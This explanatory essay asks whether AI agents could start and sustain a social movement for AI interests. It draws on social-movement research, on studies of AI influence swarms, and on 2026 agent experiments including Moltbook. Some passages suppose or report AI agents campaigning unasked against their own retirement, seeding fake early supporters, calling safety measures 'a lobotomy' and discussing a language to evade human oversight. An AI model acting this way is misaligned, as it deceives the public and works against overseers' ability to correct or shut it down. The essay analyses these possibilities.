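# Could AI agents create and sustain a real social movement around AI interests?

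## What would count as a real social movement run by AI agents?

A social movement is a lasting network of people who share an identity and act together, largely outside official channels, to win or resist a change. Examples include the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, which humans founded and led. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now do much of an organiser's routine work, such as posting, emailing and booking rooms. The question is whether they could also start a movement that real people join and keep going.

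The movement's cause would be AI interests, meaning aims that would benefit AI systems if they have interests, such as continued operation, memory, legal rights or fewer restrictions. A person can use the term without believing that AI systems have interests.

The answer depends largely on what counts as a movement. AI agents could easily produce ten thousand accounts that repeat a slogan, but few people would call those accounts a movement. A harder case is a hundred people who meet every month for two years without knowing that an AI brought them together.

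### How sociologists define a movement

In *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (2004) described the social movement as a political invention of the later eighteenth century that combined three elements. The first is a campaign, a sustained and organised public effort to make claims on some authority. The second is a repertoire of methods, such as special-purpose associations, public meetings, marches, vigils, petition drives, pamphlets and statements to the press. The third is what Tilly called WUNC, public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. For example, sober clothes and the presence of clergy signal worthiness, matching badges signal unity, signatures and full streets signal numbers, and turning out in bad weather signals commitment.

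Tilly counted something as a social movement only if it combined all the elements of his definition. Hundreds of American militia groups in the 1990s wore uniforms, held war games and refused to recognise federal authority, but he classed them as another form of politics because they lacked the full combination. Tilly's "authorities" include not only governments but also owners of property whose decisions affect many people's welfare, so a long campaign to stop an AI company from retiring a model could qualify.

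An AI could counterfeit some of these elements far more easily than others. It could produce signatures, slogans and press statements with little effort because they are text, but it would have much more trouble faking a crowd standing in the rain.

In *The concept of social movement* (1992), Mario Diani compared the definitions used by rival schools of sociologists and found that they largely agreed. He combined them to define a movement as a network of informal interaction among many individuals, groups or organisations that are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity. A single organisation is therefore never a movement, though it may belong to one. A coalition is not a movement either, because its members cooperate for a limited purpose and need not share an identity. In a movement, participants see themselves as part of it, and opponents or observers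 see them that way too. This identity can survive long periods without demonstrations.

Diani includes movements that mainly seek cultural or personal change, while Tilly looks for claims on an authority. People who only wanted their neighbours to speak more respectfully of chatbots might therefore meet Diani's definition but not Tilly's. The difference is small in practice, since a legislature or a company has to grant legal rights or an end to model retirements. A later definition by Tilly and Sidney Tarrow, reproduced in the Commons Library's *What is a social movement?*, narrows the difference further by counting the networks and solidarities behind a campaign as part of its basis.

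An older formulation of Tilly's, which Diani quotes, describes people who successfully claim to speak for "a constituency lacking formal representation". This fits AI systems, which have no vote and no standing in court, so people could claim to speak for them as others do for animals. But the participants must still be people, so a thousand AI agents agreeing with one another on a message board would not be a movement in the sense used here, however long they continued.

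### What falls short of a movement

A petition is one item from the repertoire. If a million people sign one in a week and then do nothing more, they have taken part in an event rather than a movement. A fan community has the network and often a strong identity, but no conflict. Users of a chatbot who swap stories about it are fans, and they begin to resemble a movement when they make demands of its maker and persist after the maker refuses.

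An influence operation is an organised, usually covert attempt to change what a public believes or does. It can succeed without anyone joining anything, for instance by spreading doubt. Platforms police many such operations as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", their term for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Meta in 2018 and adds that Meta has since narrowed it towards "adversarial threat actors", which excludes much coordinated activity by openly identified people.

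Astroturfing is the hardest of these to distinguish from a movement. It means a campaign that a hidden sponsor directs and presents as the spontaneous action of ordinary people. The term, taken from a brand of artificial grass, is usually credited to Senator Lloyd Bentsen, who in 1985 dismissed a flood of letters against a tax on alcohol as "generated mail". *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) separates the sponsor's openness from the authenticity of the participants, and shows that a campaign with a hidden sponsor can still have real supporters. When Bell Canada encouraged employees to post praise for its apps in 2014, the company hid its role and the reviewers were not ordinary customers. Friends of Glass, which presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass packaging, also hid its sponsor, since a public relations agency ran it for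 the glass bottle industry, but its supporters were real and sincere.

Hidden organising also doesn't settle whether a movement is real, because genuine movements do it too. Tilly observed that movements depend heavily on skilled organisers, who since 1900 have put much of their work into making planned displays look spontaneous. During the American health-care fights of 2009, some Democrats dismissed the anger at town-hall meetings as the work of Washington activists. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* replied that many of the people shouting did not look like lobbyists, and that the line between grassroots and Astroturf lobbying is harder to draw than most people think.

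AI has also made it possible to combine real supporters with machine-written messages, which Kunst and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. A central app sends a directive to thousands of supporters, an AI writes each of them a different message in their own style, and they post it under their own names. Kunst and colleagues leave open whether this gives ordinary citizens some of the collective influence that elites already have or turns them into mouthpieces.

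### Four degrees of AI involvement

"Run by AI agents" can mean several things. Here, "AI orchestrator" means one or more AI agents that plan and direct a campaign, whether or not a human set the goal. Not every campaign for AI interests would have one. The examples below are invented.

1. People use AI tools for their own cause. A retired teacher thinks AI companies should preserve old models, and asks a chatbot to draft and translate her leaflets. She makes every decision.
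2. A chatbot prompts its users to campaign. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every night reads that it is afraid of being replaced, and that he could help by telling others. He opens a forum. Other users have had similar conversations and find it. Nobody planned this, and there is no orchestrator.
3. AI agents organise a campaign whose goal a human set. The owner of a chatbot company tells a team of agents to build opposition to a bill that would limit chatbots' memory. The agents choose the slogans, recruit volunteers and hire halls, and the owner reads a weekly summary.
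4. AI agents choose the goal and organise the campaign. Agents that manage a firm's customer forum come across a notice that their model will be retired. Without instructions from anyone, they begin writing to customers and asking them to object.

It isn't always clear whether a goal is a human's or an agent's own. If a user tells an agent to "do something good for AI" and the agent decides to seek legal rights, both helped choose that goal.

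Related research on AI swarms examines how much of a campaign can run without people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, and coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easier to spot because they relied on repetition and rigid scripts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that openly labelled personal AI tools that impersonate nobody might bring more people into civic life.

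A later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), ranks AI influence operations by autonomy. The lowest level is AI-assisted content, where human operators use models to write or translate messages. Next come synthetic personas that people still largely direct, then groups of agents that change their messages and targets with less supervision. The highest level, which the paper treats as speculative, is swarms that revise their goals. Neither a flood of AI-written posts nor a set of accounts that repost messages from a central source on a schedule is enough to make a swarm. The paper finds no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale.

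Under this definition, a "goal-revising" swarm changes only its "intermediate objectives". It might drop a petition in favour of a boycott, or appeal to pensioners instead of students, while still serving the goal its sponsor gave it. Even a swarm at the highest level could therefore belong entirely to a campaign whose goal a human set. Conversely, a chatbot could nudge its users into campaigning without any swarm.

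### Why the question does not turn on consciousness

A movement for AI rights can exist whether or not AI systems are conscious, though whether they deserve rights may well depend on it. People join movements because of what they believe, and an agent doesn't need to be conscious to plan a campaign. In an essay carried by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argues that even if the consciousness people perceive in AI is not real, the social effects will be, and that human advocates will lobby for AI systems' protection. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reports an argument by Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind that public deliberation can lead people to agree on how to treat AI systems even if they still disagree about whether those systems are conscious.

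### A test for a real movement

Under these definitions, a movement is real if independent people would keep acting, at some sacrifice to themselves, even if platforms removed the fake accounts and everyone knew the AI's role.

Independent people are people nobody pays, orders or operates, which excludes both bots and Bell's employees. What people give up or put up with for the cause corresponds to Tilly's commitment. An evening a week, a subscription or mockery from colleagues counts, but two taps on a phone barely do. "Keep acting" means acting over months and across more than one event, though Diani's point about quiet periods applies, so a group that goes silent and then returns has not failed. Removing the fake accounts takes invented supporters out of the count. Disclosure then shows whether people were loyal to the cause or only to a persona that did not exist.

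The AI could stay and keep organising openly. If the members accepted this, the movement would be both real and run by AI. If they carried on without the AI, the movement would still be real, but people would be running it.

The test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely get to observe the situation it concerns. The closest case is a takedown, in which a platform or AI company removes the accounts behind an operation and often publishes a report. But a takedown can also cut members off from one another and bring them bad publicity, so a group that collapses afterwards did not necessarily lack conviction.

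The test deliberately leaves out how the group began. Suppose an AI orchestrator sets up a group to oppose the retirement of a popular chatbot and fills it with forty invented members. Three hundred real users join, and some of them start meeting on Sundays, argue over tactics and elect a treasurer. A year later the platform deletes the invented members and explains why, and a hundred and twenty people stay, write to the company again and hold their next meeting. The group began as astroturf, but it is now a small movement by Tilly's criteria, and by Diani's too if it has links to others in the same fight. Paid organisers already work between astroturf and real movements. Edward Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* describes consultants whom large companies hire to encourage the public to participate, and finds that covert "astroturf" methods often fail.

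For anyone worried about AI systems gaining influence, the important change is from astroturf to a movement. Platforms can delete a botnet's accounts, but a hundred and twenty citizens can still vote, donate, sue and lobby, and Kunst and colleagues point out that citizens' political speech is far harder to regulate than a botnet. Frank Landymore reports in *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio fears rights for AI systems could stop people from switching them off. If so, a successful movement could remove a safeguard without any AI breaking a rule. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* replies that refusing such rights also carries risks, since a misaligned system might cooperate less with humans, and some future systems might be conscious and suffer serious mistreatment. People who hold this view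 also have reason to want the test applied carefully, because it is easy to dismiss sincere advocates as an AI's puppets.

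## How do movements recruit people?

To pass that test, a campaign needs people who will give something up for it, and most people who agree with a cause never do. Klandermans (2015) notes in *Collective Action* that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, about a quarter of people said they had signed a petition, but only 6 or 7 per cent had joined a lawful demonstration in the previous year. Sociologists have spent decades trying to explain how those few differ from everyone else, and an AI orchestrator would face the same obstacles as a human organiser.

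### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson described the basic difficulty of recruiting people in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Many of the things movements want are collective goods, which everyone enjoys once they exist, including people who did nothing to bring them about. Suppose ten thousand people use a chatbot and want its maker to keep it running. If a campaign succeeds, all of them keep the chatbot, even those who never wrote a letter.

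A person who weighs only what they would gain and give up will take part if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is how much their effort raises the chance of success, *b* is what success is worth to them, and *c* is the value to them of what they give up. If keeping the chatbot is worth $500 to a user, and one more letter raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand, then writing the letter is worth five cents to that user, and few people would give up an evening for that. If everyone reasons this way, nobody writes, although they might all have been better off if everyone had written.

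Olson's solution was selective incentives, which are benefits that go only to people who take part. When Cesar Chavez organised American farm workers, he created a credit union and a consumer cooperative to attract members. Klandermans reports two objections to Olson. Pamela Oliver pointed out that someone has to pay for the incentives, so the free-rider problem recurs in funding them. An AI orchestrator might partly avoid this, since it could help members with their tax forms for free at very little cost. The other objection is that Olson treats people as deciding alone, ignoring that they talk to friends, feel solidarity and hold one another to promises.

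Evidence also suggests that free riding in Olson's sense only partly explains why people don't join movements. After the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, local residents formed an organisation to stop the plant from restarting. Walsh and Warland (1983), whose results appear in the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, found that only 13 per cent of the residents who shared its goals took part. Just 5 per cent of the non-participants said that other people could do the work, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. The most common reason, given by 26 per cent, was that they did not know the organisation existed, and another 8 per cent said nobody had invited them. AI agents could have cheaply reached these two groups, about a third of the non-participants. They could have done much less to recruit the 18 per cent who were busy with family and personal matters,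 or the 9 per cent who did not want to join any group.

### What has to be in place before people act

Olson explained why people stay at home. Later sociologists asked what changes when they don't, and they gave three main answers.

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald, in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), argued that movements appear when money, labour and organisation become available, because grievances are too common to explain the timing. Some of these resources come from "conscience constituents", supporters who do not stand to benefit themselves. Most human supporters of legal rights for AI systems would belong in this category, though users who want to keep a favourite model would not. McCarthy and Zald also suggested that skilled organisers can sometimes create the grievance. Of the three answers, theirs is the most favourable to an AI orchestrator, because AI agents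 can supply abundant labour.

In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982), Doug McAdam traced the American civil rights movement to a combination of political openings, organisations that black communities already had, and a growing belief that change was possible, rather than to outside resources alone. Churches were the most important of those organisations. *Micromobilization* describes how, during the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, ministers used the pulpit to explain the congregation's political duties, church finance committees collected money for the movement, and regular church meetings became mass meetings. Sociologists call this bloc recruitment, because organisers bring in a whole group at once.

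An AI could write to every congregation in a city in an afternoon, but it could not produce the loyalty that those churches built over generations. It would probably have to find an existing community, such as a forum of chatbot users. It would also have to wait for an opening, such as a bill or a court case. A company's announcement that it will retire a model might serve as one. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) would class this as a suddenly imposed grievance, an unexpected threat to people's rights or circumstances.

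The third answer concerns how people understand their situation. In *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (1988), David Snow and Robert Benford divided "framing" into three tasks. Organisers must say what is wrong and who is to blame, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to act. For a retired model, the frame might be that a company is discarding something people depend on, that it should keep the model available, and that it will decide by March and is counting complaints. The frame also has to fit what the audience already believes. Gerhards and Rucht, in *Mesomobilization Contexts*, found that a broad frame could unite groups with different concerns in two West German protest campaigns of the 1980s. An AI orchestrator could similarly appeal to animal advocates through suffering and to consumer groups through broken promises. It could also test hundreds of frames,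 since they are made of words. But a good frame mostly makes people agree, and most recruitment gets no further than that.

### The Dutch peace demonstration

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema compared support for a cause with participation in a study of a 1983 demonstration in The Hague against the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands. According to *Micromobilization*, 74 per cent of the people they sampled opposed the deployment, but only 4 per cent took part.

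Klandermans later described the stages in between as round fractions. Organisers had reached about three quarters of the sympathisers in some way. About one in six of the people they reached wanted to go, and about one in three of those who wanted to go actually went. As a formula:

participants = population × share sympathising × share contacted × share motivated × share able to come

Each share applies only to the people left from the stage before. In a population of 100,000, the Dutch fractions give 75,000 sympathisers, 56,250 people contacted, 9,375 motivated and 3,125 at the demonstration. That final 3.1 per cent is slightly below the study's 4 per cent because the fractions are rounded.

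Unlimited AI messaging would have made little difference in The Hague, because the peace movement was already good at reaching people and lost most of them after contacting them. If organisers had contacted every sympathiser, and the extra people had responded like the rest, participation would have risen from 3,125 to 4,167. Doubling the share of people who were motivated would have raised it to 6,250.

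By contrast, few sympathisers of a new and obscure cause have heard from anyone. The table describes an imaginary city of one million people in which 5 per cent sympathise with a campaign against retiring AI models. The figures are invented, except for the shares of people motivated and able to come, which start from the Dutch figures. Volunteers contact 2 per cent of the sympathisers in the first column, and AI agents contact 75 per cent in the other two.

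| Stage | Volunteers | AI agents, same response | AI agents, weaker response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathisers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Contacted | 1,000 | 37,500 | 37,500 |
| Motivated | 167 (1 in 6) | 6,250 (1 in 6) | 375 (1 in 100) |
| Take part (1 in 3) | 56 | 2,083 | 125 |

If messages from AI agents worked as well as contact from volunteers, they would draw enough people for a large march where volunteers would draw only a small meeting. If they motivated only one person in a hundred, the agents would still do about twice as well as the volunteers, and they would lose their advantage only if fewer than about one in 225 responded. The important unknowns are how much less people would respond to agents than to volunteers, and whether they would learn to ignore the agents' messages once every cause was using them.

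AI agents could also help with the other factors, but less directly. They might win over new sympathisers by argument. They could also send reminders and arrange lifts, which would help some people who wanted to attend, but not those who were ill or had to work. *Open Closed Mobilization patterns* (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010) treats reaching people, motivating them and helping them past such barriers as separate parts of mobilisation, so success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

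Motivation is the hardest factor to raise from outside. In the Dutch study, sympathisers needed to believe that the demonstration would have some effect and to know other people who intended to go. They did not need to expect victory, since many thought only that the demonstration would push their government to do more against the arms race.

Even signing a petition can depend on other people. In a second study, Oegema and Klandermans followed people who had said they intended to sign a petition against the missiles. About 18 per cent changed their minds within months, and almost 15 per cent of the rest never signed, so the campaign lost about three in ten willing people. The reasons were weak commitment, a lack of support from the people around them, and a lack of contact with anyone who had signed.

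### Recruits come through people they know

In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how religious and political groups had found their members. Most recruits had joined through a friend, relative or other existing contact. Hare Krishna was an exception because its members largely cut their ties to outsiders. They had few friends left to invite, so they recruited strangers in public places. In *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* (2014), Walgrave and Wouters credit the 1980 paper with starting a line of research that now treats mobilisation mainly as something that spreads through personal networks.

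Friends tend to share opinions, so those opinions might explain recruitment that seems to come from friendship. McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer helps to separate the two explanations. In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in "freedom schools". The work was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered in June. McAdam found the original applications of 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew. The project had reached all of them, and all had sympathised enough to apply.

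The applicants who went differed from those who stayed at home mainly in that they belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. Circumstances also mattered. *Micromobilization* reports, from McAdam's later book on the project, that only 2 per cent of the volunteers were parents and fewer than 10 per cent were married. The comparison doesn't prove that ties made people go, because keener applicants may simply have made more activist friends. But it shows that people can believe in a cause, sign up for it and still stay at home, and that this is less likely when they have friends taking part.

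Researchers have had to use less dangerous kinds of activism in experiments. In *Chocolate and Politics*, Boulianne and Houle (2025) asked 6,290 people in the United States, Britain, France and Canada how likely they were to boycott chocolate because of child labour in the cocoa industry. They randomly divided people into three groups. They told one group that their best friend had asked them to join, told another that the organisation Ethical Consumer had asked them, and mentioned no request to the third. Only the friend's request made people more willing to join, and its effect was larger in the United States and English-speaking Canada than elsewhere.

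These requests were imaginary and respondents didn't have to act on their answers, so the experiment measures intentions. Jeroen Van Laer's survey of members of four Belgian environmental groups, which Boulianne and Houle discuss, also recorded who turned up at a climate protest. Both personal ties and links to organisations predicted who was willing to go, but only personal ties predicted who went.

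Acquaintances can matter as well as close friends. Simonson, Block and colleagues (2024) surveyed Americans about the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 and found that weak ties and ties across social divisions, among people outside the movement, helped a small protest grow into a national mobilisation. An AI orchestrator that reached many loosely connected people might therefore do better than the older research suggests, at least when public feeling is already strong. But weak ties are still ties between people, and none of these studies tested an invitation from a machine.

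An AI could also persuade its first recruits to invite their own friends, rather than asking strangers directly. Walgrave and Wouters argue that people who have been asked are more likely to ask others, so each successful invitation could lead to several more.

### A million members who did very little

From 2007, a Facebook application called Causes let users join a campaign with a click, donate money to it and invite their friends. Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich obtained the full records of one such campaign, the Save Darfur Cause, which opposed the mass killing in western Sudan, for *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014). By January 2010 it had 1,174,612 members, and 81 per cent of them had joined through another member's invitation.

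The invitations brought the Facebook group many members, but together those members had given only $90,776, less than eight cents each. Among those who had been members long enough for a fair count, 72 per cent had recruited nobody and only 0.24 per cent had given anything. Charitable appeals by post typically bring donations from 2 to 8 per cent of the people who receive them. In one year of the same period, Save Darfur raised more than $1 million by direct mail.

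A few enthusiasts were responsible for most of the recruitment. One member personally recruited 1,196 others. Lewis and colleagues calculated that without the most influential 1 per cent of members and everyone who had joined through them, directly or indirectly, the group would have had 63 per cent fewer members and raised 47 per cent less money.

Members who had found the group themselves had more than three times the odds of donating compared with those who had been invited. The more people a member had recruited, the less likely each recruit was to donate, although the effect per extra recruit was very small. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who invited many others did not choose them carefully. AI agents contacting people on a large scale might choose better, since they could study each person before writing. They would find it harder to copy the strongest pattern in the study,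 which was that people whose recruiter had donated had about seven times the odds of donating themselves. The recruiter's example may have persuaded them, or generous people may just tend to have generous friends.

The study covers one cause on one platform, and members may have written to politicians or marched without this appearing in the data. Some researchers also think small online acts matter more than this result suggests. *Is Slacktivism Underrated?* cites Barberá and colleagues, who found in 2015 that the combined contribution of barely active users rivalled that of the committed core. That seems plausible for spreading a message, but having many people share a post does not give a movement someone to do ongoing work such as managing its money.

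### Could fake early joiners start a crowd?

Many people will act only if enough others are already acting. Klandermans describes expected turnout as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who expect few others to come have little reason to come themselves. An AI orchestrating a movement would therefore be tempted to invent its first supporters.

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how a movement might recruit people. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

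If one person's threshold is changed from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, so the protest stops at one person. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, yet only the original crowd produces a mass protest. Granovetter argued that the size of a protest can therefore be a poor guide to what people think.

Adding one fake participant would lead everyone in the second crowd to join. With one real person and one fake, the visible total is two, so both people with threshold 2 join. The total is then four, which is more than enough for the person with threshold 3, and everyone else follows. If the platform later deletes the fake participant, no one leaves, because each of the 100 people can still see 99 others.

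A movement started with fakes can also collapse when they are removed. Suppose one person has threshold 0, twenty have threshold 25, and the other seventy-nine have threshold 60. An orchestrator adds 24 fakes, which brings the visible total to 25, and the twenty people join. The total stops at 45, too low for anyone else to join. When the platform removes the fakes, each of the twenty sees only 20 others and leaves. The movement in the first case could support itself once the fake joiner had started it, but this one depended on the fakes throughout. Before the takedown, an outsider could not easily tell the two cases apart.

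The model generously assumes that everyone sees the same total, believes it, and does not mind discovering later that part of it was false. Invented joiners would also help more with a petition or a list of pledges than with a march, where people have to turn up. People also do not count everyone equally, and Granovetter himself noted that a friend's decision may carry more weight than a stranger's.

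### Why costly behaviour needs more than one contact

Damon Centola and Michael Macy's *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) distinguishes simple contagions from complex ones. News is a simple contagion because, as with a virus, one contact is enough to pass it on. Behaviour that is demanding, risky or controversial is usually a complex contagion, which people adopt only after several of their contacts have. For example, someone may think one friend eccentric for joining a strange new cause, but find the cause respectable once three friends have joined.

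The number of contacts needed to persuade someone affects which networks are useful. Suppose an organiser can arrange a thousand contacts. If one contact is enough, the best plan is to reach a thousand people once each. If each person needs to hear from three others, that plan persuades nobody, and the organiser should arrange three contacts, each from a different person, for each of 333 people. This happens naturally in close-knit groups because their members share friends.

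In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) placed 1,528 volunteers in artificial online networks and measured how many registered for a health forum after their contacts did. In clustered networks, where a person's contacts were also linked to one another, 54 per cent registered, compared with 38 per cent in random networks with the same number of contacts per person.

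The result suggests that mass messages to scattered strangers are a poor way for an AI orchestrator to spread anything demanding. But the volunteers in the experiment knew their contacts only as anonymous "health buddies" with similar interests. If several anonymous accounts are enough, a group of AI personas could supply all the reinforcement one person needs. However, registering for a forum is a much smaller step than joining Freedom Summer, where the ties were to people the volunteers could expect to meet in Mississippi.

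### Movements without strong organisations

The strongest counter-case to this emphasis on friends and organisations is *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), in which W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argued that digital media had made a second kind of mobilisation possible. In ordinary collective action, organisations build a shared identity and persuade people to adopt it. In connective action, people share a simple theme that each can adapt to their own life, and much of the co-ordination happens through the network. A student with debts and a laid-off builder could tell different stories under "We are the 99 per cent", the slogan of the Occupy protests of 2011. In Spain that year, the *indignados* filled city squares while keeping parties and unions at a distance.

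Bennett and Segerberg thought that sharing such a theme avoided part of Olson's problem, because it lets people express themselves, and people don't need a selective incentive to do something they already want to do. Other research supports the idea that many people act without an organisation behind them. Boulianne and Houle cite an American study in which 72 per cent of those who had boycotted something said the boycott was self-directed. They also cite a study of protesters in the United States which found that the internet was the most important channel for hearing about demonstrations.

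Bennett and Segerberg's model is the most promising one in the literature for an AI orchestrator. It needs no congregation or membership list, and the ability to tailor one message to every reader is an advantage. But the people they described were adapting a theme for friends and followers they already had, so recruitment still relied on personal networks. Their best cases also began with widespread anger. In polls, most of the Spanish public sympathised with the *indignados*, so the first factor in the Dutch formula, the share of sympathisers, was already high. A campaign for AI rights would probably start with far fewer sympathisers, and it would have to find them before they could spread its message.

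## Do AI agents organise for their own interests?

Before anyone can look for those sympathisers, someone has to decide to start the campaign. If AI agents reliably made that decision unasked, a movement for AI interests could begin without any human wanting one. Otherwise a person, such as a company owner or a devoted user, has to set the goal.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents still need a person to organise for their own interests. Agents readily write about exploitation, rights and solidarity, and one publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code. But in each case humans had chosen the setting and often the agent's personality, and none of the agents is known to have built a lasting campaign.

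### Agents given repetitive work

In a 2026 experiment described in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, researchers told each AI agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document under strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. The manager made the other half revise theirs five or six times, even when the work was adequate, and explained only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".

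The researchers also varied three conditions independently. Some agents had a respectful manager and others a curt one. Some learned that all four workers received equal pay, while others learned that pay depended on performance, was decided by a coin flip, or favoured a human-operated system. Half received a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards each agent answered a political survey on a scale of 1 to 7, and wrote tweets and opinion pieces about its experience.

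Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small, at about 2 to 5 per cent of the scale. They look larger as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of answers within the groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, with a *d* of −0.6, which researchers usually call medium to large. A small shift can give a *d* of this size if the agents' answers varied little. For example, 5 per cent of the scale is about 0.3 points, which gives a *d* of 0.6 if the typical spread is half a point.

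Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution, labour unions and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of the overworked agents.

The threat of shutdown is the condition most relevant to AI interests, but it doesn't seem to have had much effect. The researchers named the repetitive work as the main cause of the differences, and found no big effect from how they treated or paid the agents. If the agents had been trying to keep themselves running, the threat should have had a strong effect, although a brief warning in a pretend job may be too weak to test this.

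In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked agents to write notes to future instances of themselves. One Gemini agent wrote "remember the feeling of having no voice" and advised its successor to look for ways to appeal or, if there were none, to "simply execute the task as given". The notes rarely mentioned politics, but new agents that read notes from overworked agents gave more radical survey answers, although their own work was light. Many agents already keep similar notes to carry lessons from one task to the next, so attitudes could spread along with practical advice.

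This is still far from organising. The researchers asked for the notes and brought up unions themselves in their survey. They measured what the agents wrote and left it to later work to test whether such agents would shirk or sabotage a task. Some of the agents' writing also showed that they recognised they were in a study.

### What agents posted on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook had more agents to interact with and fewer set questions to answer. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026 as a forum like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent continuously on its owner's computer. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and Moltbook supplies instructions for visiting the forum at regular intervals.

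NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) reports that within a week, agents had formed a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed inventing a language to avoid human oversight, and complained about their users. Some also demanded rights. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) reproduces a post that called safety measures "a lobotomy" and protested that agents are discarded once a newer version is ready. A commenter pledged the support of the CAP Union (Collective of Autonomous Processors) to all agents demanding a "Right to Idle".

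Agents often wrote about themselves, but most of this writing was not political. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found language about identity in 68.1 per cent of unique messages from Moltbook's first three and a half days, though about a third of all messages were exact copies of viral templates. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined posts with at least 50 comments and found that the most common subject was the agents' own tools and infrastructure. Of these posts, 51 were about the ethics and governance of autonomous agents, and 38 were about an AI church.

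### How much of it came from people?

People could easily have written or prompted much of this material. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts,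 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

Li also traced six widely noticed themes to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Crustafarianism began with an irregular account advertising "63 Prophet seats". After a security breach closed Moltbook for 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents. The religion's share of posts then fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent, and the share of anti-human manifestos fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent. Li took these declines as evidence that people had been keeping the themes going.

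The exact percentages are doubtful, because irregular timing does not necessarily reveal a human. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts from Moltbook's first 40 days. Of the 100 most active agents still posting at the end, 99 had irregular timing, but they acted so rapidly that the paper attributed the pattern to automated scripts running in bursts. Li also describes the shutdown inconsistently, writing in one place that regular agents depended on their owners to reconnect them and in another that they resumed without help.

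Regular timing can also mislead, because an agent that posts every four hours may be following a personality file in which its owner told it to preach. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents' behaviour on Moltbook as depending mainly on their personality files, and much less on how other agents respond.

The agents even had instructions to take part. Moltbook's files included the line "communities need participation to thrive" and a checklist for agents to carry out on each visit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents changed their behaviour immediately when Moltbook imposed a firm limit, but ignored advice such as upvoting good posts until it became a step in the checklist. So even if an owner never prompted an agent to post, the agent would still be there because people had arranged it.

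### Did any group last?

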